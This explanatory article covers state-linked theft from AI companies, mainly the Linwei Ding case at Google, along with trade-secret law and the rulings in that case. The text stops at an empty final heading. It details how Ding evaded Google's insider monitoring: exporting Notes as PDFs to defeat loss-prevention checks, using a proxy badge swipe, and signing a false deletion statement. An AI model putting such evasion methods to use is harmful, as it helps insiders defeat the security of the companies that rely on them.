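# Theft of code and research from AI companies by state-linked actors: the documented cases and how monitoring missed them

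## What can be stolen from an AI company, and what makes a theft state-linked

State-linked theft of code and research from AI companies is a disputed subject because the thefts are well documented but a state's direction of them seldom is. Engineers have copied chip designs, software and internal documents from American technology companies, and computer records usually let prosecutors show which files they copied and when. Prosecutors have a much harder time showing that a government asked for the material, paid for it or stood to gain from it. US law treats stealing for a foreign government as a separate crime, economic espionage, which carries a longer sentence. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both crimes. In August, the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones, as Reuters reported in *Ex Google engineers conviction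 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

### What there is to take

The assets an AI company most wants to protect vary greatly in size and in how much a thief could do with each one alone.

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, are the bulkiest thing a thief can take and the most usable as they stand. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. Someone who copies them and has enough servers with AI chips can run the model without having paid to train it. The research organisation RAND warned in 2024 that a thief would have an almost unrestrained ability to abuse the model, since copying the weights does not copy the developer's filters and usage rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, so that copying such a large file would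 be slow and would stand out as unusual traffic. The weights give a thief at most part of the knowledge needed to train the next model.

That knowledge sits in training methods, which are tiny by comparison. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough estimate of their value. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival a year behind could in principle get almost three times as much out of the same chips by learning what the leader knows, though it would still need the chips, the data and people able to use the method. But a method can be short enough to explain in a conversation. It can also be found on laptops, in shared documents, in chat channels and in researchers'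 memories, and a visitor can pick it up from a screen.

Source code is text, so even a large body of it fits on a memory stick. A thief can read it to learn the methods or adapt it for training runs elsewhere, though much of a big company's code depends on hardware and internal tools that outsiders lack.

Chip and data-centre designs are also mostly documents. According to the Courthouse News article *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, the material in the Ding case came to 1,255 files and an estimated 14,000 pages, which an ordinary personal cloud account can easily hold. Designs can save a competitor years of engineering, but the competitor still needs a manufacturer capable of making the chip. The software that joins thousands of chips into one machine is probably more portable than the chip designs.

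Unpublished results and strategy papers may be only a few pages long. A rival can learn from the results which ideas worked and which failed. The failures can be worth as much as the successes, because the rival can skip those expensive experiments. Plans for products, budgets and chip purchases help a competitor or a government decide what to do next, but they aren't enough to build anything.

### Insiders and outsiders

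An insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it. An outsider has to get access first, by breaking into the network or by deceiving or paying someone who has it. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the network, by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Insider and outsider theft overlap. A foreign intelligence service that recruits an engineer is an outsider working through an insider, and a hacker who logs in with a stolen password appears in the company's systems as the employee it belongs to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which training methods could leak. The experts they consulted rated the human routes, including recruitment of staff and weak internal procedures, as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from the least capable to the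 most. Some leaks involve no thief, as when a researcher says too much in a conference talk or to a friend.

### The two crimes

American prosecutors mostly rely on two sections of the U.S. Code that Congress passed in 1996, *Economic espionage* (section 1831) and *Theft of trade secrets* (section 1832). Both concern trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

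"Reasonable" is a modest standard, and a company does not have to hide its machines from the employees who work on them. The Congressional Research Service's legal guide *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) cites an appeals court decision about the tyre maker Goodyear, which had fenced its factory, checked its visitors and made them sign confidentiality agreements. The court held that a jury could find these measures sufficient.

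To convict someone of theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove five things:

1. The information was a trade secret.
2. It related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it.
3. The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received it without permission.
4. The defendant meant it to bring an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. The thief counts as someone else.
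5. The defendant intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm.

Economic espionage requires only the first and third of these, plus that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of that government. Congress meant "benefit" broadly, to include strategic, tactical and reputational gains.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
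|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone but the owner | A foreign government, or its instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic or other |
| Intended or known harm to the owner | Required | Not required |
| Link to commerce | Required | Not required |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Usual maximum fine for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |

Under both sections, the defendant's state of mind matters more than the outcome. A conviction doesn't require that anyone profited, and an attempt or conspiracy carries the same maximum penalty as a completed theft. Courts disagree about how much the defendant must have understood. Some require proof that the defendant knew the information had the general character of a trade secret, while the Justice Department holds that knowing it was someone else's proprietary information is enough.

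The hardest question under section 1831 is often who counts as a foreign government. A company can qualify as a "foreign instrumentality", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section limits to bodies that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. The test is whether the government in practice directs what the company does, whatever the size of its stake. The Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, quotes the congressional record on this point: a majority stake is not enough, and a stake of only 10 percent does not rule a company out. If a foreign company steals a secret with no sign of government sponsorship or a coordinated intelligence effort, the guidance refers prosecutors to section 1832.

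On Judge Vince Chhabria's reading, a person acting alone can commit economic espionage for a government that never hears of it. Ding's lawyers had argued that a government must have arranged the theft, but Chhabria rejected that argument in 2025, as Courthouse News reported in *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Chhabria also set a limit that prosecutors found hard to meet, which is that the intended or known benefit must go to the government itself. A benefit to the country's economy or to the thief's own business is not enough.

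### Five grades of state link

"State-linked" can describe anything from a spy service's operation to a start-up's job offer, so the five grades below rank ties to a state from closest to loosest.

1. Directed by the state. An official tells someone what to take. Messages setting the task would establish this, and so would payments tied to particular files or the testimony of a go-between. The nearest American case is about white pigment and has nothing to do with AI. According to the indictment, as the law firm Sidley describes it in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, Chinese officials enlisted Walter Liew, a California engineer, to get hold of DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, and Liew supplied it to a state-owned group under contracts worth roughly $28 million. Liew received a 15-year sentence in 2014.

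2. Recruited by the state. A government body signs the person up without asking for any particular secret. One route is a talent plan, a Chinese government programme that recruits experts from abroad with money, posts or support for companies. An application, a contract or an award letter proves the relationship. Linking it to the theft takes something more, such as a clause or a message that calls for the employer's technology.

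3. Funded by the state. Public money pays the thief or the company that receives the material. Bank records, grant agreements and share registers can show this, but governments everywhere subsidise technology companies, and a subsidy does not show that the officials who granted it knew of a theft.

4. Offered to the state. The thief, unasked, tries to interest a government in what the stolen material makes possible. Pitches, memos and funding applications are the evidence, and their dates matter. At a hearing in June 2026 Chhabria doubted that Ding's plans in September or October could prove what Ding had intended the previous April, when the copying was going on.

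5. Received by a business in the country. A private company gets the material, and the government benefits, if at all, only in the loose sense that the country's industry does. Job offers and company registrations establish where the material was going. They are no evidence of a state role. A commercial recipient in China, as The Next Web put it in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, "is not the government of China".

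Nationality does not count as evidence on this scale. A passport, a birthplace or a flight home does not show whom a person works for, so a case that rests on them does not qualify for even the fifth grade.

The grades also don't match the two crimes neatly, so the charge is a poor measure of how closely a state was involved in a theft. A thief who plans to offer chip designs to a ministry may be guilty of economic espionage even if the ministry knows nothing about it. Prosecutors may charge a theft directed by an intelligence officer as ordinary theft of trade secrets, because they can't prove the officer's role or the proof is too sensitive to show a jury.

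### How companies watch their staff

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) of Ding gives an unusually full list of one company's defences. Prosecutors had a reason to be thorough, because information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The listed defences are fairly typical of a large technology company.

The first safeguard is to limit access. Google opened its most sensitive files only to employees whose work concerned them, and it required every device to identify itself before joining the network. Some companies restrict model weights further. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to authorise access to them. These limits reduce the number of people who could steal the files, but they do little to stop an engineer who needs the files for the job.

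Activity logs record what each account does, including logins and file transfers to storage services such as Google Drive or Dropbox. A log does not stop any of this activity, so its value depends on whether and how soon a person or program examines it.

Data loss prevention software monitors file transfers and flags or blocks those that appear to send confidential material outside the company. It may run on the employee's laptop, on the network or inside a cloud service. It typically checks a file's contents, such as a confidentiality label or a passage that matches a known document, and its destination, such as a personal account. Rules determine whether the software records the transfer, alerts an analyst or blocks it. Strict rules interrupt a lot of legitimate work, so companies set many of them only to record.

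Google monitored where employees were by combining door-badge times with the internet addresses they logged in from. Software and human analysts searched these records for suspicious activity. A badge swipe at an office in one place and a login from another would raise an alert. Google also told staff to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically restricted network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran.

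Companies run exit checks when someone resigns or comes under suspicion. They review the person's recent transfers, lock or take back the laptop, and may ask for a signed statement that the person has kept no copies, which is only reliable if the person is honest.

### What each kind of record can establish

The public knows about these thefts from five kinds of record, which rank roughly by how rigorously an opponent has been able to test them.

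A verdict after a trial ranks highest because the defence has cross-examined the witnesses and the jury has had to find every element beyond reasonable doubt. It settles only those elements, so a conviction for theft of trade secrets does not establish whether a state was involved. A judge can also overrule a jury, as in Ding's case. An acquittal means that the evidence fell short, but it may come without an explanation. When a California judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, of economic espionage, the Daily Journal reported that the one-page order contained no real discussion of the reasons.

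A guilty plea is nearly as good a source for the facts the defendant admits. But the two sides negotiate those facts, often as part of a deal to drop other charges, which are then neither proved nor disproved. If the agreement doesn't mention a foreign government, that may be more a result of the negotiation than of the evidence.

A grand jury that indicts has decided only that there is probable cause, normally after hearing only the prosecution. The indictment can still look like a finding because it can run to dozens of dated, specific paragraphs. Prosecutors charged the Pangang Group, the state-owned buyer in the titanium dioxide case, in 2012. They permanently dropped the case in July 2026, a week into the trial, and gave no explanation in their notice, according to Sidley.

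Companies' own disclosures rank lower still. A company holds the logs and often knows better than anyone what was taken, but it chooses what to publish with customers, investors and sometimes a lawsuit in mind. It can usually establish that an account copied certain files, though it is much less able to determine who wanted them.

Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know whether a state directed a theft, since an intercepted message or a source inside a foreign service can show an official giving the order. They seldom publish the evidence, so outsiders usually cannot check their claims. Sanctions raise a similar difficulty because the government does not have to persuade a jury before imposing them. In October 2026, two months after Chhabria's ruling, the US government sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Ding, and Beijing objected strongly, as ABC News reported in *Beijing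 blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

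## A case tried in full: how Linwei Ding copied Google's AI infrastructure documents

The Ding case has a fuller public record than any other theft from an AI company. Grand juries indicted him in March 2024 and again in February 2025. At an 11-day trial in January 2026, prosecutors showed a San Francisco jury his private messages, his notes and the activity logs from his work laptop. His lawyers disputed what Google's documents were worth and why he wanted them, but did not seriously dispute that he had copied them.

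### The engineer and the recruiter

Ding joined Google in May 2019 from the chip-design industry, where he had worked for Marvell and Cadence after a master's degree at the University of Southern California. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, and his part of it made graphics processing units (GPUs) work efficiently. Most companies use GPUs to train AI models, and Google buys them from Nvidia. Ding also worked with the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google designs itself. He therefore had legitimate access to internal documents about both kinds of chip, the machines that hold them and the software that connects them. His employment agreement forbade him to use this material for anyone but Google, or to take outside work that conflicted with Google's business.

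According to The Wire China, a business magazine that covered the trial in detail, Ding used the Notes application on his work MacBook to keep a summary of a self-help book, advice to himself on getting along with colleagues, and text and screenshots from Google's internal website, Moma.

In August 2020, a little over a year into the job, Ding began exchanging messages with Julian Li, a recruiter in China. They stopped for a time and resumed in May 2021, when Ding sent a CV. By early 2022, Li had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. Meituan, a delivery company, thought he had too little experience in GPU research and development. Technical staff at another company worried that Google builds so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere. Prosecutors later argued that Ding stole the documents to make up for these gaps in his knowledge.

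An introduction to Yuan Ye went better. He was the chairman of Rongshu Lianzhi, a Beijing start-up, and wanted a chief technology officer. Rongshu worked on ways for organisations to analyse data together without exposing it, and had recently taken an investment from Ant Group, the payments company.

### Nearly a year of uploads

Ding and Yuan talked by video in May 2022, probably on the 5th. On 21 May Ding turned 129 notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a Google Drive folder in his personal account. He did the same in June and July, and by then he had moved nearly 600 documents out of Google's network. Prosecutors later classed 55 of them as trade secrets.

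Ding copied text and images from Google's documents into Notes, exported the notes as PDF files and uploaded those to his personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this method helped him avoid immediate detection. A member of Google's security team testified that it removed details the monitoring software relied on. Prosecutors told the jury that he had copied documents over 18 months ending in April 2023, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that figure is right, he began copying documents into his notes in about October 2021, some seven months before he first uploaded any of them. That fits the defence's picture of an engineer who wrote everything down, but it doesn't explain why he uploaded the notes.

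In June, after the first upload, Rongshu formally offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus a bonus and shares. He accepted but stayed at Google. In August Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned Moma and suggested he tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the rules covered the documents but not the knowledge of someone who had left the job. That distinction is real, since engineers may generally take their skills to a new employer. But the message is awkward for the defence, because Ding evidently understood that the documents were off limits and already had hundreds of them in his own account.

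Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 while still a Google employee, and from December he attended investor meetings to raise money for Rongshu. Yuan and Ding changed their plans in response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November. By February they were discussing a "Plan C", under which they would buy many AI chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100, and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. In March they hired a consultancy, which helped them write a pitch to raise $5 million to $8 million. Yuan named the project Zhisuan, meaning "smart computing". The pitch described Ding as having led the design and development of a Google accelerator system.

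Three prominent investment firms met them in April 2023, and none invested. Sinovation Ventures saw demand for the product but wanted a fuller explanation of the implementation before judging whether the plan would work. In closing arguments, prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. About 50 of the alleged trade secrets were in this later batch. The charged period ends on 17 April 2023, the day when, according to the indictments, Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was the company's chief technology officer. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but it mattered a good deal because prosecutors could not show that Ding opened the uploaded files or sent them to anyone.

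Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April. The last upload of the series went into his account on 2 May.

### A company of his own

By 30 May 2023 Ding, as chief executive of Zhisuan, was applying on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. According to the indictments, the company had been founded by then, though he did not register Shanghai Zhisuan Technology until October. Lu Qi, a former head of Microsoft's search engine Bing, had set up MiraclePlus in 2019 after leading the short-lived Chinese branch of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley programme. MiraclePlus normally invested $300,000 for a 7 percent stake.

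Prosecutors said that Ding lied to get into MiraclePlus. The application asked for a product video, so on 19 August he uploaded one from his work computer and shared the link. A MiraclePlus executive watched it three days later. According to the prosecution, the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built.

The form also asked for professional references. Ding named a Google vice-president of engineering, three levels above him, who had never met him and had not agreed to help. Prosecutors said Ding had created the email account he listed for the vice-president. When an intern at MiraclePlus wrote to that address to ask for a conversation, the reply was friendly and said a phone call would be preferable to video. The next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus admitted him at the end of August.

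In the autumn Ding hired three employees, one of them part-time, and toured China looking for partners. He told Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had talked of investing 10 million yuan alongside others. He also met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing and signed a cooperation agreement with a university in Sichuan. In early December he applied to a talent plan in Shanghai. These approaches became the core of the espionage charges. While he was making them, after a colleague admired their pitch, Ding wrote that he wouldn't dare go back to the United States for some time.

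On 24 November 2023, Ding presented Zhisuan at MiraclePlus's investor day in Beijing. On one slide, he described himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build a computing platform of tens of thousands of chips. On another, he credited his team with developing Google's platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it" for Chinese conditions. Five days later, he sent his staff a document with much the same message.

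This is strong evidence of what Ding wanted to build, but much weaker evidence that he could build it. Founders have reason to exaggerate when asking for money, and prosecutors told the jury that Ding had lied to investors about his credentials.

### The checks that could have caught him

Google's systems logged the uploads as they happened, but no one acted on them at the time. Access limits helped little because Ding's job required him to read many of the documents.

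Ding stayed in China for 147 days during the winter of 2022 to 2023. Google had rules on working from abroad, but neither indictment mentions an alert from those months or explains where Google thought he was.

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded 66 files from Google's network to a different personal account, again from China. This upload led to the first alert that prompted a human inquiry. Some of the files contained information about employees, so Google's security staff suspected that Ding might be about to change jobs and recruit his colleagues. The suspicion was reasonable given those files, but it made the matter look much less serious than it was.

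Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, interviewed Ding by video on 8 December, at nine in the morning in California and one in the morning where Ding was. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding seemed dishevelled and did not appear to be in the office. Ding said that he had no other job, wasn't looking for one, and had wanted the files as evidence of his work. He then signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's non-public information, and Fuller closed the case.

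More than 1,000 confidential files were still in the other account. Google could have found the record of those uploads on 8 December, because it found them in Ding's network history three weeks later. Instead, the inquiry relied on Ding's word about what he held. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, says he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after signing the statement.

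Before leaving for China, Ding gave his door badge to an intern and asked the intern to swipe it occasionally at the office so that Ding would seem to be there. Cameras recorded someone else scanning it on 4, 6 and 8 December, the last of which was the day of Fuller's interview. The intern told the court that Ding had not mentioned raising money for a start-up, and that colleagues often swiped for one another after Google began requiring people to return to the office.

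The trick should have made detection more likely, because a badge in California and a laptop in China should have set off Google's "Impossible Location Signal". According to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch, and investigators discovered the swipes only when they reviewed the camera footage at the end of the month.

Ding returned to California in late December with a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. On the 26th he told his manager that he was leaving. Two days later he tried to open a series of documents on Moma and was denied access to some of them, the only time access limits are known to have stopped him.

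On the night of 28 December, someone outside Google, who has not been publicly identified, told the company about the Beijing presentation. The tip required no inside knowledge, because MiraclePlus had published a summary the day after the event, with a description of Zhisuan's business and a biography of Ding. Google cut off Ding's access to its internal network about an hour after the warning and searched his past activity.

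The lockout cut Ding off from the network but left his laptop working. At half past seven the next morning he entered the Google campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Around eight he deleted thousands of exported PDF files from the laptop, emptied the trash and removed the voice changer. Google locked the laptop remotely half an hour later. Ding wrote to his supervisor that there must have been some mistake. Deleting the files destroyed little evidence, because the laptop logged the deletions and the uploaded copies were still in his personal account.

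Google's security staff collected the laptop and Ding's work phone on 4 January 2024, and the company referred the case to the FBI on the 5th. Agents discovered that he was booked to fly on 7 January and hurried to get a search warrant. At about six in the morning on 6 January, at least 18 officers came to his house, broke down the door and took his passport and devices. A week later, the FBI used a second warrant to get the contents of both personal accounts.

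The time to discovery was 587 days, from the first upload on 21 May 2022 to 29 December 2023, when, according to the indictments, Google learned of the presentation. Counting to Fuller's interview instead gives 566 days, but Google did not yet know about the main theft. The series of uploads had ended 241 days before the discovery, so Google could no longer prevent the copying. It could only stop Ding from leaving with the files, with one day to spare.

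### How many files?

Accounts of the case give very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 129 files | The first upload, on 21 May 2022 | The Wire China |
| Nearly 600 documents | Uploads from May to July 2022 | The Wire China |
| More than 500 files | Different files holding confidential information in the first personal account | Justice Department, March 2024 |
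| More than 1,000 files | The same account and period, in the later indictment | US Department of Justice, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything prosecutors said he transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Courthouse News |
| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part of that material alleged to contain trade secrets | The Wire China |
| 66 files | The December 2023 upload to a second account, outside the totals above | The Wire China |

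Both figures cover uploads to one account between the same two dates, and each is a minimum, so the rise from 500 to 1,000 between the two indictments does not mean that prosecutors had found a second theft. The 14,000 pages included 4,374 screenshots. Some reports called the pages files. *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described a prosecutor as telling the jury about more than 14,000 files, which is almost certainly a slip for pages.

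The alleged trade secrets made up about one in twelve of the documents Ding copied, and about one in six of the pages. Prosecutors did not have to show that the rest were trade secrets. Much of the rest was confidential in the ordinary sense that Google did not want it to leave the company, and taking such material can breach an employment contract without being a crime.

### What the documents described

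Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips working at once. The model is too big for one chip, so software splits the work among many. Each chip computes its part, then must exchange results with others before continuing. A slow connection or a failed machine can hold up all the chips, leaving expensive hardware idle. A company that is good at preventing these delays gets more training out of the same number of chips.

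The later indictment sorted the alleged secrets into seven categories, all about this infrastructure. None covered model weights or training data.

Three concerned TPUs. One covered the chip itself, including its instruction sets and details of its four main components: the core that does most of the arithmetic, a second core for calculations in which most of the values are zero, the connection to fast memory, and the link between TPUs. Another covered the performance and operation of TPU chips and the machines and larger systems Google builds from them. The last covered the software that manages resources inside a TPU and assigns groups of linked TPUs to different jobs.

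Two more categories dealt with GPUs. Google does not make these chips, but it designs the machines that hold them and the systems that connect, power and cool thousands of them. The documents described those machines and the software that lets the chips communicate and assigns them to jobs.

The other two were about Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes over communication work a server's main processor would otherwise do. One described the card's custom chip component, which moves large amounts of data with little delay, and the second described the card's software.

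The first indictment had a separate count for the cluster management system, the software that ranks incoming tasks and assigns them to hardware across a data centre. Zhisuan proposed to sell the same kind of software. It planned to buy Nvidia chips, so the documents on GPU systems and cluster software were probably the most directly useful to it. Detailed TPU specifications would mainly help a company that designed chips, which Zhisuan did not do at that stage. But prosecutors argued that Ding also intended to work with a body controlled by the Chinese government on custom chips for machine learning.

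### What the documents were worth

The government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to develop. Steve Novak, a defence expert, examined the 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system from them, in whole or in part.

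These two opinions don't entirely conflict, because a set of documents can contain far too little detail to rebuild a data centre from and still save months for a team that is already building one. Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complicated puzzle, and said that the value lay in the billions Google had spent on the infrastructure. That fairly describes how Google makes money from its data centres, but it doesn't show that a competitor would learn nothing from the design.

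The defence had a stronger argument on secrecy. Its lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Such broad access would be hard to reconcile with the indictments, which describe access as restricted to employees whose duties related to the subject. Some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice, while others, including a picture of a cartoon, had one for no obvious reason. The law requires only reasonable protection, and Google did have guards, logins and signed agreements. But Google had published some of the technology in patents, and anything it disclosed there was no longer secret.

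On intent, the defence argued that Ding made the notes to remember his own work. His habits support this to some extent, since he had kept notes from his first day and many had nothing to do with chips. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

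Ding had offered a similar explanation to the FBI on the morning of the search. Agents questioned him in a police car, where he spent more than three hours, according to Courthouse News. He told them he took confidential notes only for his career. When an agent asked whether Google might regard a Chinese start-up as a competitor, he said he hadn't thought of it like that. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria excluded the interview because the agents had not told Ding of his right to remain silent, so the jury never heard it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

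The personal-notes explanation is most believable for 2021, when the notes were still on a company laptop, and becomes less believable with each later step. A person who wants to remember old work has no need to falsely state that he had deleted it, or to download the same files to a private computer shortly before resigning. The theft charges did not require a transfer, and no evidence at trial showed that anyone else received a copy. That limits what can be said about the damage, though Ding may have used what he had learned from the documents without reopening them.

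### The verdict

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation. Each of the seven categories of trade secrets carried one count of theft and one of economic espionage.

Jurors also had to mark which of the alleged trade secrets they found proved. They marked only 15 of 112, according to the defence's motion for an acquittal or a new trial, as reported in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The defence counted 112 secrets where prosecutors had spoken of 105 documents, possibly because some documents fell into more than one category. The conviction on every count implies that the jury accepted at least one secret in each of the seven categories.

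The defence's later filing, as summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), claimed only that the jury had not found the other 97 proven beyond a reasonable doubt, not that it had declared them worthless or public. Three hours for 112 items also comes to less than two minutes each, so the marks may not reflect a close study of every document. Even so, the split is a reason to treat the large figures in this case with caution. Prosecutors described a theft of 14,000 pages and 105 secret documents, and the jury found only a small fraction of either proven.

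That was enough for the theft convictions, which Chhabria refused to overturn in June 2026. The judge cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August and sentenced Ding in September to a day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing.

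## Whether the Google theft served the Chinese state: the rulings and their comparisons

The jury that convicted Linwei Ding of stealing from Google also found that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria, who had doubted this since before the trial, set the finding aside less than seven months later. His main reason was that the copying prosecutors charged ended in April 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies starts that September.

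### The ruling that let the charges go to trial

Ding's lawyers asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the charges in 2025. At a hearing that April, he indicated that the request would probably fail, but said he had a nagging feeling that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, as Law360 reported in *USA v. Ding*.

In the order that followed, Chhabria rejected the defence's argument that the law requires a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. According to Courthouse News, he also held that the thief need not have disclosed the secrets to anyone.

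The remaining question was what Ding had intended. Prosecutors alleged that he knew of China's national AI plans and wanted to help carry them out. Chhabria found it "dubious" that he meant to benefit the government rather than use an opportunity it was offering him. But prosecutors also alleged, citing an internal company memo, that Ding's company, Zhisuan, meant to provide services to public universities and city governments, and Chhabria held that this was enough.

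The allegation about the memo was enough only to let the case go to trial. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they describe a crime, so Chhabria did not yet have to decide whether the memo proved anything about Ding's state of mind while he was copying the files. The US Justice Department's indictment mentions a memo of this kind dated 14 December 2023, nearly eight months after the last day covered by the espionage counts.

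### What prosecutors showed the jury

Most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from Ding's efforts to promote Zhisuan.

| Date | Evidence | Connection to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Talks with possible partners | They included a state-owned investor and a government-sponsored technology zone |
| 17 November 2023 | Presentation for staff and potential investors | It cited a 2017 State Council plan for AI and rules on generative AI from seven agencies |
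| December 2023 | Application to a talent plan in Shanghai | It promised to help China match the international level in computing infrastructure |
| 14 December 2023 | Internal Zhisuan memo | It listed government agencies and universities among intended customers |

The presentation is the weakest of these pieces of evidence. The State Council, China's cabinet, had called for high-performance computing infrastructure, and founders in many countries quote their governments' plans to persuade investors that there will be demand for their products. The presentation shows that Ding had noticed where public money might go.

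The talent plan application is better evidence because Ding addressed it to a government programme and promised a national benefit. The jury also heard testimony about why China set up talent plans. But applicants tend to write what reviewers want to read, and the programme's purpose doesn't show what an applicant was thinking a year earlier.

The memo and the talks are the most specific evidence. After the verdict, the US Department of Justice said the evidence showed that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working on custom machine-learning chips. An entity that gets a working supercomputer benefits from it even if it pays full price.

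The jury had to determine Ding's intentions without his answers to the FBI, which Chhabria had excluded in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025). In the same order, Chhabria allowed prosecutors to use what agents had found on Ding's devices. Ding had given the agents his passwords, and Chhabria reasoned that knowing the passwords to one's own phone and computers is not incriminating.

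Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said in his closing argument that Ding had apparently intended for months to do things he never did, and that the government was asking jurors to "speculate", according to Bloomberg Government. The jurors convicted Ding on every count the next day.

### Why Chhabria overruled the jury

A judge can replace a guilty verdict with an acquittal only if no rational jury could have found every element of the crime proven beyond a reasonable doubt. This test favours prosecutors, and judges seldom acquit under it. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quoted Chhabria as calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

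In June 2026 Judge Chhabria rejected a defence claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported. Two weeks later he upheld the theft convictions and put off the espionage question.

Chhabria had set out most of the reasoning on that question at hearings in May and June:

1. The intent must exist when the defendant commits the crime. All seven espionage counts ran from 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Ding intended or knew of a benefit to the Chinese government at some point in those months.

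2. The theft was complete by the spring of 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, Chhabria accepted that each upload could count as a theft, because Ding was taking different information each time. After the last one, he had everything.

3. The evidence about state bodies came from later in the year. In June the judge called it a "real stretch" to find that Ding had the required intent when he uploaded files that spring, as Courthouse News reported.

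4. The download of December 2023 could not close the gap. Ding copied the stolen files from his online account to his own computer that month, when he was already pursuing state partners. But Chhabria doubted that moving files he had already stolen "to a different medium" was a new theft. The judge also told prosecutors that they had never presented it to the jury as one.

On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding had intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that, at most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

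Ding's disorganisation probably helped him. Chhabria called his conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), argued in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. It is hard to believe that someone who changes employers, products and investors within a year has a settled plan to serve a government.

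Some press accounts made the ruling sound broader than it was. The Next Web correctly reported that prosecutors had never proved Ding "was working for China", but the 2025 ruling did not require them to prove it.

### The government's reply

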